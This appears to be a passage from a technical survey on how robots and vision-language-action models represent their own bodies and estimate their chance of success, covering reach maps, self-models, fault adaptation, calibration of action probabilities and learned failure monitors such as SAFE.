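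In a mock kitchen, human raters judged SayCan's plans correct for 84% of 101 instructions, and the robot carried out 74% of the instructions. Without the learned estimates of each skill's chance of success, only 67% of the plans were correct. The estimates made the most difference on 11 instructions that depended on the current state of the robot and its surroundings, where seven plans (64%) were correct with them and two (18%) without.

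These chances describe competence, not feasibility, and may come from a different policy than the one the robot runs. Ahn and colleagues trained the policies for some skills to imitate demonstrations, which worked better at the time, but took all the success estimates from policies trained by reinforcement learning. SayCan also only ranks its options, so even if every skill is almost certain to fail, it will run the one with the highest score unless "done" scores higher. A correct plan may be beyond the robot's competence. When Ahn and colleagues added skills for opening and closing drawers, all 21 plans were correct, but the robot completed only 33% of them.

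### PhysVLM: a map of reachable space

Reach can be calculated from an arm's measurements without any attempts. Take a flat arm with an upper link of 40 cm and a lower link of 30 cm. The distance r from shoulder to hand depends on how far the elbow bends, θ:

r² = 40² + 30² + 2 · 40 · 30 · cos θ.

With a straight elbow, the hand reaches 70 cm. If the elbow bends no further than 120°, the hand can't come closer than 36 cm, so a cup 25 cm away is also out of reach. A tool that lengthens the lower link by 15 cm raises the minimum to 43 cm and the maximum to 85 cm.

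Zhou, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *PhysVLM*, turned this kind of calculation into an image that a vision-language model can read:

1. The software tries many combinations of joint angles within the arm's limits, calculates where each would put the hand, and stores the results in a three-dimensional grid.
2. A depth camera measures the distance to every visible point. The software converts each point to the robot's coordinates and looks it up in the grid.
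3. It greys out the areas of the depth image that the hand can't reach, and the model receives the result together with the ordinary photograph.

The model therefore has to learn what the grey areas mean but not the geometry of each arm. Zhou and colleagues tested the model, PhysVLM, on 1,300 questions about six arms, four simulated and two real. A correct answer earned 5 points and a wrong one 1, and they expressed the average as a percentage of 5. PhysVLM scored 71.0, and GPT-4o scored 57.0 without the map. A model that got everything wrong would still score 20, so if no answer earned partial credit, PhysVLM answered about 64% of the questions correctly and GPT-4o about 46%.

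Much of PhysVLM's lead came from the simulated arms, which were the same four types used for some of its training data. On the two real arms, PhysVLM scored 64.1 and 63.0, while GPT-4o scored 66.6 and 68.1 when it also received the map, so a general model could use the map without special training. Distance alone was less useful than the map. When Zhou and colleagues gave PhysVLM a plain depth image instead, its average fell from 74.8 to 62.4 in simulation and from 63.5 to 58.1 on the real arms.

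In some planning tests, objects were out of range, so a correct plan had to move the robot closer first. Even with the map, PhysVLM succeeded in only 48.4% of these tasks, compared with 35.8% for GPT-4o. When everything was within reach, GPT-4o did better (75.9% against 69.2%). The map shows where the hand could be, but not whether the arm can get there past a shelf or hold the hand at the angle needed to grasp a cup's handle.

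### iAm.md: a written self-description

*iAm.md* (Guarino, Musumeci and colleagues, 2026) described the robot in a text file that a model reads before it writes control code. A program generates the file once for each robot setup. It starts from the robot's URDF, a file in a standard format that lists links, joints and their limits, and adds what it finds by inspecting the software running on the robot. The file covers the robot's structure, motors, sensors and software functions. If the program can't establish a value, it writes "unknown".

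The file also separates when a command counts as complete from its physical result. For TIAGo, the one-armed robot in the test, it marks as unknown whether the gripper is still holding an object, because the robot has no sensor to confirm this. A planner that reads this entry has a reason to check the camera before reporting that the robot has the cup.

To test the file, Guarino and colleagues asked a coding agent based on GPT-5.6 Sol to write a program that would make a simulated TIAGo pick up a drink can and place it on a sofa. With the file, the agent produced a working program in 50 minutes, and 4 of the 10 grasps it attempted along the way succeeded. Without the file, it ran out of time after 110 minutes, and all 19 grasps it attempted failed. It had to work out the gripper's dimensions by trial and error, and its first 13 attempts to calculate joint angles for a hand position failed.

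The comparison is weak evidence because it has only one run per group. The agent kept revising the same program during each run, so the 29 grasps were not independent. If they had been, chance alone would have put all four successes in the group with the file less than 1% of the time. The comparison also tested whether the description helps an agent complete a task, not whether the agent can predict which tasks it will fail.

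### A model of the body learned from movement

A robot can also work out its shape by moving. In 2006, roboticists at Cornell University showed this with a four-legged robot that had eight motorised joints and two tilt sensors. The robot made a random movement and recorded how its body tilted. Its software generated 15 models of the body that might explain the readings, then searched for the movement for which the models' predictions differed most. The robot made that movement, and the new readings helped to rule out bad models. After 16 rounds, the software used the best model to plan a way of walking.

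When the researchers removed part of a leg, the software used the same process to detect that the leg was shorter and produce a different gait. Across 30 experiments per method, the software inferred the right body structure more often when it chose movements this way than when it chose them at random.

The robot could not measure how wrong its best model was, but it could roughly estimate this from how much the candidates disagreed. Disagreement and error were moderately correlated (0.425, where 1 is perfect agreement in rank). After the damage, however, the software considered only changes in the size of the limbs, not in their arrangement.

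Later robots learned from cameras. In *Full-Body Visual Self-Modeling of Robot Morphologies* (2021), a network learned to predict which parts of space the robot's body would fill, given its joint angles. *Teaching Robots to Build Simulations of Themselves* (2023) describes a network that learned from video of a robot's random movements. Chen and colleagues extended the approach to a humanoid with 29 joints that shared the scene with a person. Using the learned model, the robot brought its hand within 10 cm of a small light in 44 of 50 trials. It put its arm through a hole 20 cm wide in 10 of 14 trials.

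The humanoid's model covers shape but not weight or balance, so the researchers had to support the robot while it copied whole-body poses. They connected the model to motion-planning software, not to a language model, which would still need a way to query it.

The four approaches need different work when the body changes, for example when an engineer fits a longer gripper:

| Approach | What it supplies | What a new gripper requires |
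|---|---|---|
| SayCan | A chance of success for each skill | New attempts, to relearn the chances |
| PhysVLM | An image with unreachable areas in grey | A new grid, calculated from the new measurements |
| iAm.md | A text file of limits, functions and unknowns | A new file, generated from an updated specification |
| Learned self-model | The space that the body fills in each pose | New recordings of the robot moving |

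### Keeping track of the body during a task

A planner that knows its body's dimensions still has to keep track of where that body is. *HumanCLAW* (Siyao, Gu and colleagues, 2026) tests this with HumanCLAW-Bench, a set of 1,218 simulated tasks in 41 houses. A vision-language model sees from a humanoid's viewpoint and chooses a movement for each half-second, such as walking a certain distance, turning or sitting down. A separate program carries out the movement and keeps the body from falling over, but walls and furniture still block it. Failures therefore come mostly from the model's choices rather than poor motor control.

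In every task, the model had to find an object and stop within 20 cm of it. In 597 tasks, the object was a bed, couch or toilet, and the model also had to sit down. The best of the nine models, Gemini 3.1, found the object in 64.9% of tasks and reached it in 42.4%. It completed 16.8% of the 597 tasks that included sitting down, or about 100. Four of the other models completed at most 0.2%.

The main difficulty came after the humanoid had recognised the object. Across all nine models, it found its target in 5,473 attempts but failed to reach it and stop in 3,706 of them. In 30% of these failures, the model declared that the humanoid had arrived while it was still too far away. In another 20% it had arrived but kept going, and in 14% it kept trying to walk forward while stuck against an obstacle. The humanoid also failed to sit down in 513 of the 726 attempts in which it reached the seat, and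 in 58% of those failures it sat down on nothing.

Collisions were common too. Depending on the model, the body touched something other than the floor in 35% to 51% of steps, most often with the legs and feet. In one case the humanoid's arm knocked over a chair that had been in plain view moments earlier, and the model did not register the contact.

Before some movements, Siyao and colleagues used a separate prompt to ask the model a narrower question about the current image, such as whether the path was clear or the seat was directly behind the body. When they removed this check in a 100-task trial with Gemma 4, the share of targets reached fell from 27% to 2%.

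The models received only images and a text record of earlier steps. They had no readings of the body's position and no sense of touch, so they couldn't feel a bump into a table as a person would. Siyao and colleagues acknowledge that these missing signals, rather than a missing ability, could explain the models' shortcomings. The nine models they tested also predate GPT-6 Astra, so the scores are a poor guide to the newest planners.

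### Weight, wear and faulty sensors

Whether an arm can lift something depends on where the object is as well as how heavy it is. The turning force, or torque, that a horizontal arm needs at the shoulder to hold a mass m at a distance r is

τ = m · g · r,

where g is 9.8 m/s². If the shoulder motor has 5 newton-metres to spare, it can hold a one-kilogram jug at 50 cm (4.9 newton-metres) but not at 70 cm (6.9). A single payload figure on a data sheet can therefore be too generous at full stretch, and a photograph of a closed carton doesn't reveal whether it is full. None of the tests above checked whether a model knows how much its arm can lift.

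Sensors and wear have received more attention. In *LIBERO-RIG*, Cui, Wang and colleagues (2026) changed only the robot's hardware in LIBERO, a simulated set of household manipulation tasks. They moved cameras, wore down the gripper pads, made movements too strong or too weak, and added noise to the position readings, each at five levels of severity. The VLAs received no warning of the changes. Across the eight models that completed all the tests, success fell from 93.2% on the normal robot to 76.7% at the middle level and 50.9% at the highest. Moving the main camera lowered success the most. The study did not ask the models to estimate their own success, but a robot that still reported its normal 93% at the highest level would overestimate itself by 42 percentage points.

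Noise in the hand position reported to the models made no difference. One model, OpenVLA-OFT, still succeeded in 97% of attempts on one group of tasks when the reported position was completely wrong, which suggests that it located the arm by sight. But when the program that controls the motors received 2 cm of noise, the model's success rate fell from 96% to 47%. A VLA that ignores its position readings may also be unable to use them to notice a fault.

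Training on varied camera images did not help with faults that leave the image unchanged. A version of OpenVLA-OFT trained this way coped better with moved cameras, but did no better when a calibration error made the arm move in slightly the wrong direction.

### When the body changes

A description of a robot's body can become outdated when the robot is damaged, much as older adults in some experiments judged themselves by the strength they used to have. One remedy is to tell the model about the damage. *Health-Conditioned Vision-Language-Action Models for Malfunction-Aware Robot Control* (2026) gives the model a number from 0 to 1 for each joint. A joint at 0.6 has 60% of its normal strength and range, and a joint at 0 is locked. This works only if a person or another program has already diagnosed the fault.

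*CAPABLE* (Khoshnazar, Dehghani Tezerjani and colleagues, 2026) has the robot infer the damage itself. A program compares the last 16 commands with how each joint responded, and estimates how much of a commanded movement the joint still makes. It uses these estimates and the arm's geometry to add a small correction to the VLA's next movement. One network handles every joint, so it can recognise a fault in one joint after learning from faults in others.

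They tested this on 28 LIBERO tasks by locking a joint that had never failed during training. The VLA alone succeeded 24.8% of the time, and adding the program raised that to 59.3%. A network of the same size that didn't treat the joints separately scored 17.4 points lower. The program uses its estimates to compensate for damage, but doesn't use them to decline tasks or report a lower chance of success. The arm still failed in about four out of ten attempts, so its owner would also need to be told that success was less likely.

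A robot can't find some faults by comparing its commands with its joint readings. *Self-Adaptive VLA for Robust Robot Deployment* (2026) considers a joint sensor whose zero point has shifted through wear. If the shift is 5°, the robot may command 30° and read 30° while the joint is at 25°. The robot needs outside evidence, such as a camera image of the hand, to discover the error.

The Cornell robot made exploratory movements to learn about its body, but such movements could make damage worse. In *Robust Embodied Self-Identification of Morphology in Damaged Multi-Legged Robots* (2025), a robot instead walks with its usual gait while a motion sensor records its movement, and software compares the recording with simulations of different missing or failed legs. A robot can also skip the diagnosis and adjust its control until it works again. According to *Damage Adaptation in Seconds for Architected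 Materials* (2026), building a new model of the body takes more data than adjusting the control but handles much larger changes.

A robot also has to decide when its old self-assessment no longer applies. The test that Conlon and colleagues run throughout a task uses a number called the surprise index. It is the total probability, under the robot's own predictions, of everything less likely than what the robot observed:

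SI(e) = Σ p(x), summed over all outcomes x with p(x) < p(e).

Suppose a delivery robot predicts a 70% chance of seeing no craters ahead, a 22% chance of one, 6% of two and 2% of three. If it sees one crater, the index is 0.06 + 0.02 = 0.08. If it sees two, the index is 0.02. Conlon and colleagues set the threshold at 0.05, so seeing two craters would trigger a new round of simulated deliveries and a new estimate of success.

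They ran 100 simulated deliveries under each condition. When the obstacles stayed where the robot expected them, reassessing was no better than estimating once at the start. When the obstacles moved without the robot's knowledge, the robot that reassessed completed significantly more deliveries.

If the predictions are correct and the observations continuous, the index falls below the 0.05 threshold by chance in 5% of checks. Over 20 independent checks, the probability of at least one needless reassessment is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. A needless reassessment uses only computing time, whereas lowering the threshold could leave a real change undetected.

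Conlon and colleagues changed the robot's surroundings but not its body. To detect a worn joint in the same way, a robot would need to predict how the joint should respond to each command. Khoshnazar and colleagues already train their network to make such predictions, so engineers could in principle use an unexpected response from the arm to trigger a new success estimate as well as a corrected movement.

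## Reading confidence from a robot's own action probabilities

Some VLAs choose each movement from a fixed list of options and give every option a probability. An engineer can read these probabilities without adding a sensor or recording any failures, which makes them the easiest way to estimate whether the robot will succeed. However, they describe only the robot's next movement rather than the whole task.

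### From a movement to a score

OpenVLA, a VLA with seven billion parameters that anyone can download, controls an arm with seven numbers: three for the hand's direction of travel, three for its rotation and one for the gripper. *OpenVLA* (2024) explains how the developers adapted the language model Llama 2 to produce these numbers. They took the range of each number in the training data, left out the most extreme 1% at either end, and divided the rest into 256 equal bins. Then they reassigned Llama 2's 256 least-used tokens so that each stood for one bin. For each action, the model writes seven tokens in a row, as it would write part of a sentence.

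For each of the seven numbers, the model gives every bin a probability, and the robot uses the most probable bin. Zollo and Zemel average the seven winning probabilities to get a success estimate:

c = (1/7) · Σ_d maxₖ p_d(k),

where p_d(k) is the probability of bin k in dimension d. If the winning bins have probabilities of 0.90, 0.80, 0.70, 0.90, 0.95, 0.85 and 0.99 as the arm sets off towards the cup, the mean is 0.87, and the robot reports an 87% chance of fetching it. Multiplying the seven gives 0.36, which is the model's probability for that exact movement. The mean is therefore not the probability of any particular event, and only a comparison with results can show whether it works as a success estimate.

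### Why a sure movement can belong to a failing attempt

For each image in the recorded demonstrations, OpenVLA's training raises the probability of the bins that match what the demonstrator did next. A high probability therefore roughly means that demonstrators tended to make that movement in similar-looking situations. The training does not take into account whether the robot's own attempts succeed.

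Zollo and Zemel hypothesize that a policy is more likely to succeed when it is surer of its next movement, and they set out to test this. They reason that a policy tends to be both sure and successful in familiar situations, and less so in unfamiliar or ambiguous ones.

The probability a model gives an action can be a poor guide to whether the action will succeed. If the gripper has closed beside the cup's handle, the model can still be nearly certain that the next movement is to lift the arm, even though the cup will stay on the shelf. If the cup is out of reach, a model that has only seen demonstrators succeed may stretch the arm towards it with full certainty. Probabilities can also be low for actions that would work. When the arm could pass a bottle on the left or the right, the model may give each route about 50%, although both lead to the cup. Probability can also spread over neighbouring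 bins that differ by a tiny distance, which lowers the score without affecting the task.

### Four VLAs before their first movement

Zollo and Zemel tested OpenVLA, MolmoAct, UniVLA and NORA on four LIBERO task sets. Spatial varies the position of a bowl, Object varies the item the robot must put in a basket, Goal varies the task within one scene, and LIBERO-10 has longer tasks. They also tested two compressed versions of OpenVLA on the first three sets, making 22 combinations. In each, the robot made 500 simulated attempts, 50 at each of ten tasks. The researchers recorded the estimate before the first movement, when declining a task is still safe, and sorted the attempts into 12 groups of equal size to calculate the ECE.

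The table gives the success rate and the ECE for the uncompressed models.

| Model | Spatial | Object | Goal | LIBERO-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 83%, 0.088 | 88%, 0.060 | 76%, 0.151 | 53%, 0.381 |
| MolmoAct | 86%, 0.113 | 94%, 0.046 | 85%, 0.129 | 77%, 0.175 |
| UniVLA | 97%, 0.162 | 96%, 0.082 | 96%, 0.116 | 93%, 0.134 |
| NORA | 89%, 0.099 | 96%, 0.210 | 88%, 0.065 | 67%, 0.184 |

For OpenVLA and MolmoAct, calibration error was lower on task sets where the robot succeeded more often. OpenVLA's large error on LIBERO-10 probably means that its estimates stayed high while its success rate fell to about 50%. UniVLA and NORA did not show this pattern. NORA's calibration was worst on the set where it succeeded most often. Its estimates there must have been mainly too low, because a 96% success rate leaves little room for overestimates.

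Zollo and Zemel suggest that the difference comes from what the tokens represent, though they did not test this explanation. In OpenVLA and MolmoAct, each token belongs to one dimension of the movement. UniVLA picks four codes from a list of 16, and another part of the model turns those codes into movement. NORA compresses a whole stretch of movement into tokens that mix all the dimensions. UniVLA's success rates also span only four percentage points, so any trend would be hard to detect.

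The Brier score rose with the failure rate for all four models, but so does the score of a constant estimate equal to the success rate s, which is s(1 − s). For OpenVLA on Spatial, this constant would score 0.828 × 0.172 = 0.142, while the action probabilities scored 0.150. The constant has the better (lower) score in all 22 combinations. It has a slight advantage because it uses the success rate of the same attempts it is scored on, but the result fits a check by Zollo and Zemel. When they replaced every estimate in a combination with the average estimate, the Brier score generally changed little. The probabilities before the first movement therefore contained little usable information about which attempts would fail.

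The low ECEs in the table don't contradict this, since a constant estimate can be well calibrated. Even a perfectly calibrated robot that succeeds 88% of the time would show an ECE of about 0.04 by chance with groups of this size, so OpenVLA's 0.060 on Object is close to the best possible.

Calibration also depends on how the token probabilities are combined. On average, the arithmetic mean had the lowest ECE (0.137), followed by the geometric mean (0.145), the highest single probability (0.148) and the lowest single probability (0.270). For UniVLA, however, the highest probability did best, with an ECE of 0.049 compared with 0.123 for the mean. This looks like a coincidence, because the highest of several token probabilities is nearly always close to 100% and UniVLA succeeded in about 96% of its attempts. For OpenVLA, which failed in a quarter of its attempts, using the highest probability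 gave an ECE of 0.251.

### Calibration halfway through an attempt

The probabilities become more useful once the robot is moving. Zollo and Zemel measured the calibration error of OpenVLA and its 8-bit version at each percentage of an attempt's duration on the Spatial, Object and Goal sets. In all six cases, the ECE and Brier score improved sharply until about halfway, then levelled off or worsened, sometimes almost to where they had started. The gap between the average estimates for successful and failed attempts was also widest around the middle. UniVLA showed a similar rise and decline. In *VLAConf*, Huang, Gu and colleagues (2026) found the same early improvement with OpenVLA-OFT, a later version of OpenVLA. The ECE of its action probabilities fell from 0.21 before the first movement to 0.09 halfway.

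The late decline is to be expected, because the number describes movements. If the cup has fallen to the floor, the chance of success is close to zero, but the model may still assign high probability to the movements that return the arm to its resting position.

A robot could not apply this finding directly, because the halfway point of an attempt can't be determined until the attempt ends. Zollo and Zemel calculated the percentages from the length of each completed attempt. If one attempt succeeds after 100 steps and another fails after 220, their midpoints are steps 50 and 110. A robot in use would need another measure of progress, such as the expected duration of the task.

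They also tried averaging the estimates over time. When they averaged over all steps so far, the Brier score kept improving until the end of the attempt, but the ECE generally got worse. This average ranked failed attempts lower, but it varied so little that even groups of attempts that nearly all failed had high estimates. A correction fitted to past attempts could lower those estimates.

To show how a robot might use the signal, the researchers picked out attempts at putting a wine bottle on a rack. They considered a hypothetical rule that would stop the arm if the estimate was among the lowest 10% for that stage of the task and the hand was near an object. In one attempt, the estimate dropped between 20% and 40% of the way through and stayed low, and the robot knocked the bottle over. The rule could have stopped the arm before it touched the bottle. In another, the estimate started low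 but recovered, and the robot succeeded. The researchers also report a successful attempt in which the estimate fell below the threshold during the grasp, which would have triggered a false alarm. They chose these examples and did not measure how often the rule would help.

### Averaging over 20 rewordings

"Pick up the coffee cup" and "grab the mug" ask for the same thing, but a VLA may assign different probabilities to its movements after each. Zollo and Zemel treat the choice of words as noise and average it out. A language model, GPT-4o-mini, writes r = 20 versions of the instruction. The VLA calculates an estimate c⁽ⁱ⁾ for each one from the same camera image, and the robot reports

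c_ens = (1/r) · Σᵢ c⁽ⁱ⁾.

Only the original instruction controls the arm. The robot discards the movements that the VLA proposes for the other versions.

| Model and task set | ECE, original wording | ECE, 20 rewordings | Brier, original wording | Brier, 20 rewordings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, Spatial | 0.088 | 0.053 | 0.150 | 0.145 |
| OpenVLA, Object | 0.060 | 0.036 | 0.108 | 0.105 |
| OpenVLA, Goal | 0.151 | 0.116 | 0.207 | 0.197 |
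| MolmoAct, Spatial | 0.113 | 0.114 | 0.134 | 0.134 |
| UniVLA, Spatial | 0.162 | 0.157 | 0.064 | 0.064 |
| NORA, Spatial | 0.099 | 0.092 | 0.105 | 0.105 |

OpenVLA's expected calibration error (ECE) fell by 40% on Spatial and Object and by 24% on Goal. The other models' ECE fell by at most 7%, and MolmoAct's rose slightly. Using more rewordings generally reduced OpenVLA's ECE further, and the improvement remained when the researchers changed the prompt used to generate them.

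The Brier score hardly moved, however, so the method mostly shifted the estimates as a whole and did little to separate successes from failures. This may be because the developers had fine-tuned each model on a single wording of every task, so unfamiliar wording would lower a model's confidence, which helps if its estimates are too high. That would explain why OpenVLA gained most and UniVLA, whose estimates on Spatial were mainly too low, gained almost nothing.

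The rewordings also changed what the arm would have done. OpenVLA's first hand movement was exactly the same as with the original instruction for only 10% of the rewordings on Goal and for 43% on Object. The differences were mostly small, though, and the gripper command agreed more than 99% of the time. The average therefore includes the model's certainty about movements that the robot never makes.

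Huang and colleagues independently tested the method on OpenVLA-OFT, adding a correction fitted to past results. Its ECE during an attempt was 0.028, the lowest of the methods they compared. But its Brier score was 0.165, and always estimating 78%, the robot's overall success rate, would have scored about 0.17. They conclude that the estimates clustered around the average success rate. The method was also slow, taking 713 milliseconds per estimate compared with 65 for the plain action probabilities, though Zollo and Zemel point out that processing the rewordings in parallel can remove most of the delay. Huang and colleagues were promoting a rival method, but the comparison with a constant estimate is fair to both methods.

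### A separate correction for each dimension

If a robot has a record of past attempts, its owner can correct the estimates directly. Platt scaling does this with a curve that has two adjustable numbers:

g(c) = 1 / (1 + e^−(αc + β)).

The engineer chooses α and β so that the corrected estimates fit the recorded successes and failures as well as possible under the logarithmic score. With α = 4 and β = −2.75, for example, an estimate of 90% becomes 70% and one of 60% becomes 41%. As long as α is positive, the correction doesn't change how the attempts rank from most to least likely to succeed.

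Zollo and Zemel found that one curve does not suit all seven dimensions of a movement. When they treated the winning probability in each dimension as a success estimate of its own, the ECE of the worst dimension was up to twice that of the best. They suspect that uneven training data is partly responsible, since nearly every demonstration opens or closes the gripper but few turn the wrist far. Their remedy gives every dimension its own curve and then averages the results:

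c̃ = (1/D) · Σ_d 1 / (1 + e^−(α_d · maxₖ p_d(k) + β_d)),

where D is the number of dimensions. For OpenVLA, this means fitting 14 numbers instead of two.

They tested separate curves on MolmoAct and the three versions of OpenVLA, using the Spatial and Goal sets. For each test, they fitted the curves to a random 100 of the 500 attempts and measured the ECE on the other 400, repeating this 1,000 times. Separate curves consistently gave a lower ECE than a single Platt curve or three other standard corrections, by almost 20% in some cases. Unlike a single curve, they can also change how the attempts rank by confidence, because they let uncertainty about the gripper count for more than uncertainty about the wrist.

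The 100 attempts came from the same tasks and simulator as the other 400, so the test can't show whether the curves would still fit after a distribution shift, such as a moved camera or a new gripper.

### CalVLA: training the policy on its results

Rather than correct the estimates afterwards, Godwin (2026), in *CalVLA*, changed the policy itself, so that OpenVLA's probabilities would be higher in attempts that succeed. He let the unmodified model attempt LIBERO-10 tasks from 500 starting positions and set aside 350 for training, 50 for choosing settings and 100 for the final test. From the training attempts he made 11,378 pairs, each with one moment from a success and one from a failure at the same task, after nearly the same fraction of the attempt's duration. Training then reduced the penalty

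L = [max(0, 0.2 − c⁺ + c⁻)]²,

where c⁺ is the average winning probability at the moment from the success and c⁻ at the moment from the failure. If the two are 0.85 and 0.80, the penalty is 0.15² = 0.0225. It disappears once the success leads by 0.2. Training adjusted about eight million added weights and left the original seven billion alone.

Godwin measured discrimination by averaging the probabilities up to step 130 and up to step 260, computing an AUROC for each, and taking the mean of the two. The result was 0.45 before training, slightly worse than guessing, and 0.74 afterwards. Godwin combined the seven dimensions differently for the two figures, but the trained model still reached 0.73 with the rule used for the first figure.

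The robot's success rate fell from 58% to an average of 55% across three training runs, which ended at 58, 54 and 53 successes out of 100. A drop this small may be due to chance, but the penalty is also a plausible cause. It applies to whole attempts, so it can lower the probability of a good movement because the robot later dropped the cup.

As an alternative that leaves the policy unchanged, Godwin trained a linear readout, a weighted sum of the model's internal activations, to predict failure from the same attempts. It reached an AUROC of 0.64. CalVLA scored 0.10 higher, but the 95% interval for that difference runs from −0.01 to 0.20, so the test did not establish that CalVLA is better. On the 50 attempts used for choosing settings, the readout scored higher, with 0.70 to CalVLA's 0.63. Unless CalVLA's lead holds up in larger tests, the readout is the more attractive choice because it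 cannot make the robot clumsier.

CalVLA's training teaches the model to score successes above failures by a fixed margin, so its output is also not yet an estimate of how likely the robot is to succeed. Godwin did not test calibration or use the score to trigger alarms.

### Giving more weight to critical moments

A robot can carry a cup smoothly for ten seconds and spoil the attempt in one. Tang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Shifting Uncertainty to Critical Moments*, argue that averaging over a whole attempt hides such moments. They measure uncertainty by entropy, which takes all 256 bins into account:

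H = −Σₖ p(k) · ln p(k).

The entropy of the action probabilities is 0 when the model is certain of one bin and about 5.5 when all bins are equally likely. If a failed attempt lasts 300 steps and the entropy is 1 except for 30 steps around the grasp, where it is 3, the average is 1.2. A successful attempt with a steady entropy of 1.3 would look riskier by this measure.

Tang and colleagues changed the score in three ways. First, they averaged the entropy over a sliding window, typically about 70 steps (three and a half seconds), and kept the highest average. In the example, this gives about 1.9 for the failure and 1.3 for the success. Second, they gave more weight to steps where a command reverses direction, as when the hand shakes back and forth. Third, they ran an automatic search on half of the attempts to choose the window length, the weight for reversals and a separate weight for each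 dimension of the movement. The table shows the AUROC on the other half, with OpenVLA as the policy.

| Score | Spatial | Object | Goal | LIBERO-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average over the whole attempt | 0.845 | 0.542 | 0.641 | 0.468 |
| Highest window | 0.908 | 0.765 | 0.837 | 0.699 |
| Highest window, reversals weighted | 0.919 | 0.772 | 0.841 | 0.738 |
| All weights chosen by search | 0.936 | 0.793 | 0.811 | 0.838 |

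Most of the gain came from the window. Taking the single highest value did worse than the plain average, because successful attempts also contain brief, harmless peaks. The search gave the gripper the maximum weight on all four task sets, which makes sense for tasks that depend on a grasp. Settings chosen on Spatial alone still gave AUROCs of 0.780, 0.819 and 0.715 on the other three sets, so the method was not just overfitting to one set.

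The evidence on reversals is weaker. On Object and Goal, the search gave almost no weight to steps with a reversal, the opposite of the method's premise. Reversals alone raised the AUROC on LIBERO-10 only from 0.468 to 0.508.

Another reason for caution about the large gains is that these scores cover complete attempts. Failed attempts often last longer because the robot keeps trying until time runs out. Longer attempts contain more windows, and so more chances for a high value, which means the score may partly measure duration. An owner who wants to save the cup needs to know how well the score works five seconds into an attempt. Godwin's scores at fixed steps come closer to measuring that, although by step 260 they cover only attempts that are still running.

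### Real robots and continuous movements

Zollo and Zemel, Godwin, and Tang and colleagues all worked in LIBERO with models that developers had fine-tuned for its tasks. A simulator makes thousands of attempts practical, but it leaves out worn joints, delays and much of the sensor noise that affect a real robot. One test on a real arm was discouraging. In *INSIGHT*, Karli, Shangguan and Fitzgerald (2025) recorded 160 attempts in a toy kitchen by π0-FAST, a VLA that outputs its movements as tokens, and labelled every step at which the robot needed help. A threshold on average entropy caught about 80% of those steps, as intended, but only about a third of its alarms came when the robot needed help. Predictors trained on the sequence of entropy values did better.

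How closely action probabilities track the quality of a robot's work can also depend on the task. In *Evaluating Uncertainty and Quality of Vision-Language-Action-enabled Robots*, Valle, Lu and colleagues (2025) had engineers rate the quality of 908 successful attempts by simulated robots. OpenVLA's higher action probabilities went with better ratings when it picked up an object (a rank correlation of 0.44), but had almost no relation to the ratings when it moved one object near another (−0.09).

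Many current VLAs do not produce such probabilities. *OpenVLA* and its predecessors chose from bins, but *Vision-Language Models Are Joint Denoisers in Robotic Action Generation* (2026) notes that newer models generate continuous movements. A common technique is flow matching, which starts from random numbers and refines them in several steps into a stretch of movement. π0 and π0.5 introduced it to VLAs, and according to *Neuro-Symbolic Safety Guidance for Vision-Language-Action Models via Constrained Flow Matching* (2026), other developers have adopted it widely. *Physical AI* (2026) describes a simpler alternative in OpenVLA-OFT, which can calculate the movement directly as a set of numbers. Neither method outputs a list of options whose probabilities an engineer could average.

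Valle and colleagues partly worked around this for π0 by reading token probabilities from an earlier stage of the model, before it refines the movement. The results were inconsistent across tasks. Higher probabilities correlated with better ratings when the robot picked up an object (0.60) but with worse ratings when it put one object on another (−0.66). Huang and colleagues instead estimate confidence for π0.5 from its internal activations, which are available whatever form the movements take.

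## Learning to predict success from recorded successes and failures

A VLA's action probabilities describe its next movement, and the simplest scores built on them ignore how earlier attempts turned out. An alternative is to record many attempts, note which ones failed, and train a small program to recognise the signs of failure. Collecting enough failures takes robot time, but the program learns from whether each attempt succeeded, which is what the owner cares about.

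The usual procedure has five steps:

1. Run the policy on a range of tasks. At each step, save the VLA's internal activations or its action probabilities.
2. Label each attempt as a success or a failure. One label covers the whole attempt.
3. Train a small network to turn the saved numbers into a failure score, leaving the policy itself unchanged.
4. Test the network on whole tasks that were absent from its training data.
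5. Use recorded successes to set the score that triggers an alarm.

The fourth step guards against a shortcut. If a robot nearly always fails at stacking bowls and rarely fails at fetching a cup, a network could predict failure well just by recognising the bowls, which wouldn't help it predict failure on a new task.

### SAFE: reading failure from internal activations

Gu, Ju and colleagues (2025), in *SAFE*, built the monitor that most later studies compare theirs with. They plotted the internal activations of the VLA π0-FAST in two dimensions and found that activations from failing attempts gathered in the same region across different tasks, suggesting that a single predictor could work for many tasks. In one attempt, the activations stayed outside this region until the robot dropped a pot.

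SAFE reads the activations of the VLA's last layer, just before the model converts them into a movement. It therefore also works with VLAs such as π0 that produce continuous movements and have no action probabilities. Gu and colleagues tried two designs, each with only one or two layers to keep it from memorising the training tasks.

The simpler design, a multilayer perceptron (MLP), rates each step separately and adds up the ratings:

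s_t = Σ σ(g(e_τ)), summed over all steps τ up to t.

Here e_τ is the activations at step τ, g is the network, and σ maps the network's output to a value between 0 and 1. Training raises the total score in failed attempts and lowers it in successful ones. After 100 steps the score can be as high as 100, so it is not a probability. The other design, an LSTM, is a recurrent network that carries a memory from one step to the next. Its score stays between 0 and 1, and at every step training pushes it towards 1 if the attempt failed and towards 0 if it succeeded.

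In simulation, Gu and colleagues held out three of the ten LIBERO-10 tasks and, in another simulator called SimplerEnv, one of four tasks. The table shows the AUROC on the held-out tasks. The "nearest cases" method trains no network and checks whether the current activations are closer to stored ones from successes or from failures.

| Policy and tasks | Average action probability | Nearest cases | SAFE, MLP | SAFE, LSTM |
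|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, LIBERO-10 | 0.52 | 0.69 | 0.73 | 0.72 |
| π0-FAST, LIBERO-10 | 0.58 | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| π0, LIBERO-10 | – | 0.70 | 0.73 | 0.71 |
| π0, SimplerEnv | – | 0.71 | 0.85 | 0.80 |
| Average | 0.55 | 0.74 | 0.78 | 0.77 |

Most of the improvement over action probabilities came from using the activations together with recorded outcomes, since even the simple lookup averaged 0.74. SAFE's lead of three or four points over the lookup is less certain because each result averages only three random choices of held-out tasks. SAFE adds less than a millisecond per step.

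The MLP's running total can be higher for failed attempts simply because they usually last longer. Francis-Meretzki and colleagues removed this effect by counting scores only up to the length of the shortest attempt at each task. In their test, the MLP's AUROC for π0-FAST on unseen LIBERO tasks was 0.68, compared with 0.80 in the original study. The LSTM, which does not add up its scores, reached 0.86. The two studies also held out different tasks, which may explain part of the MLP's drop.

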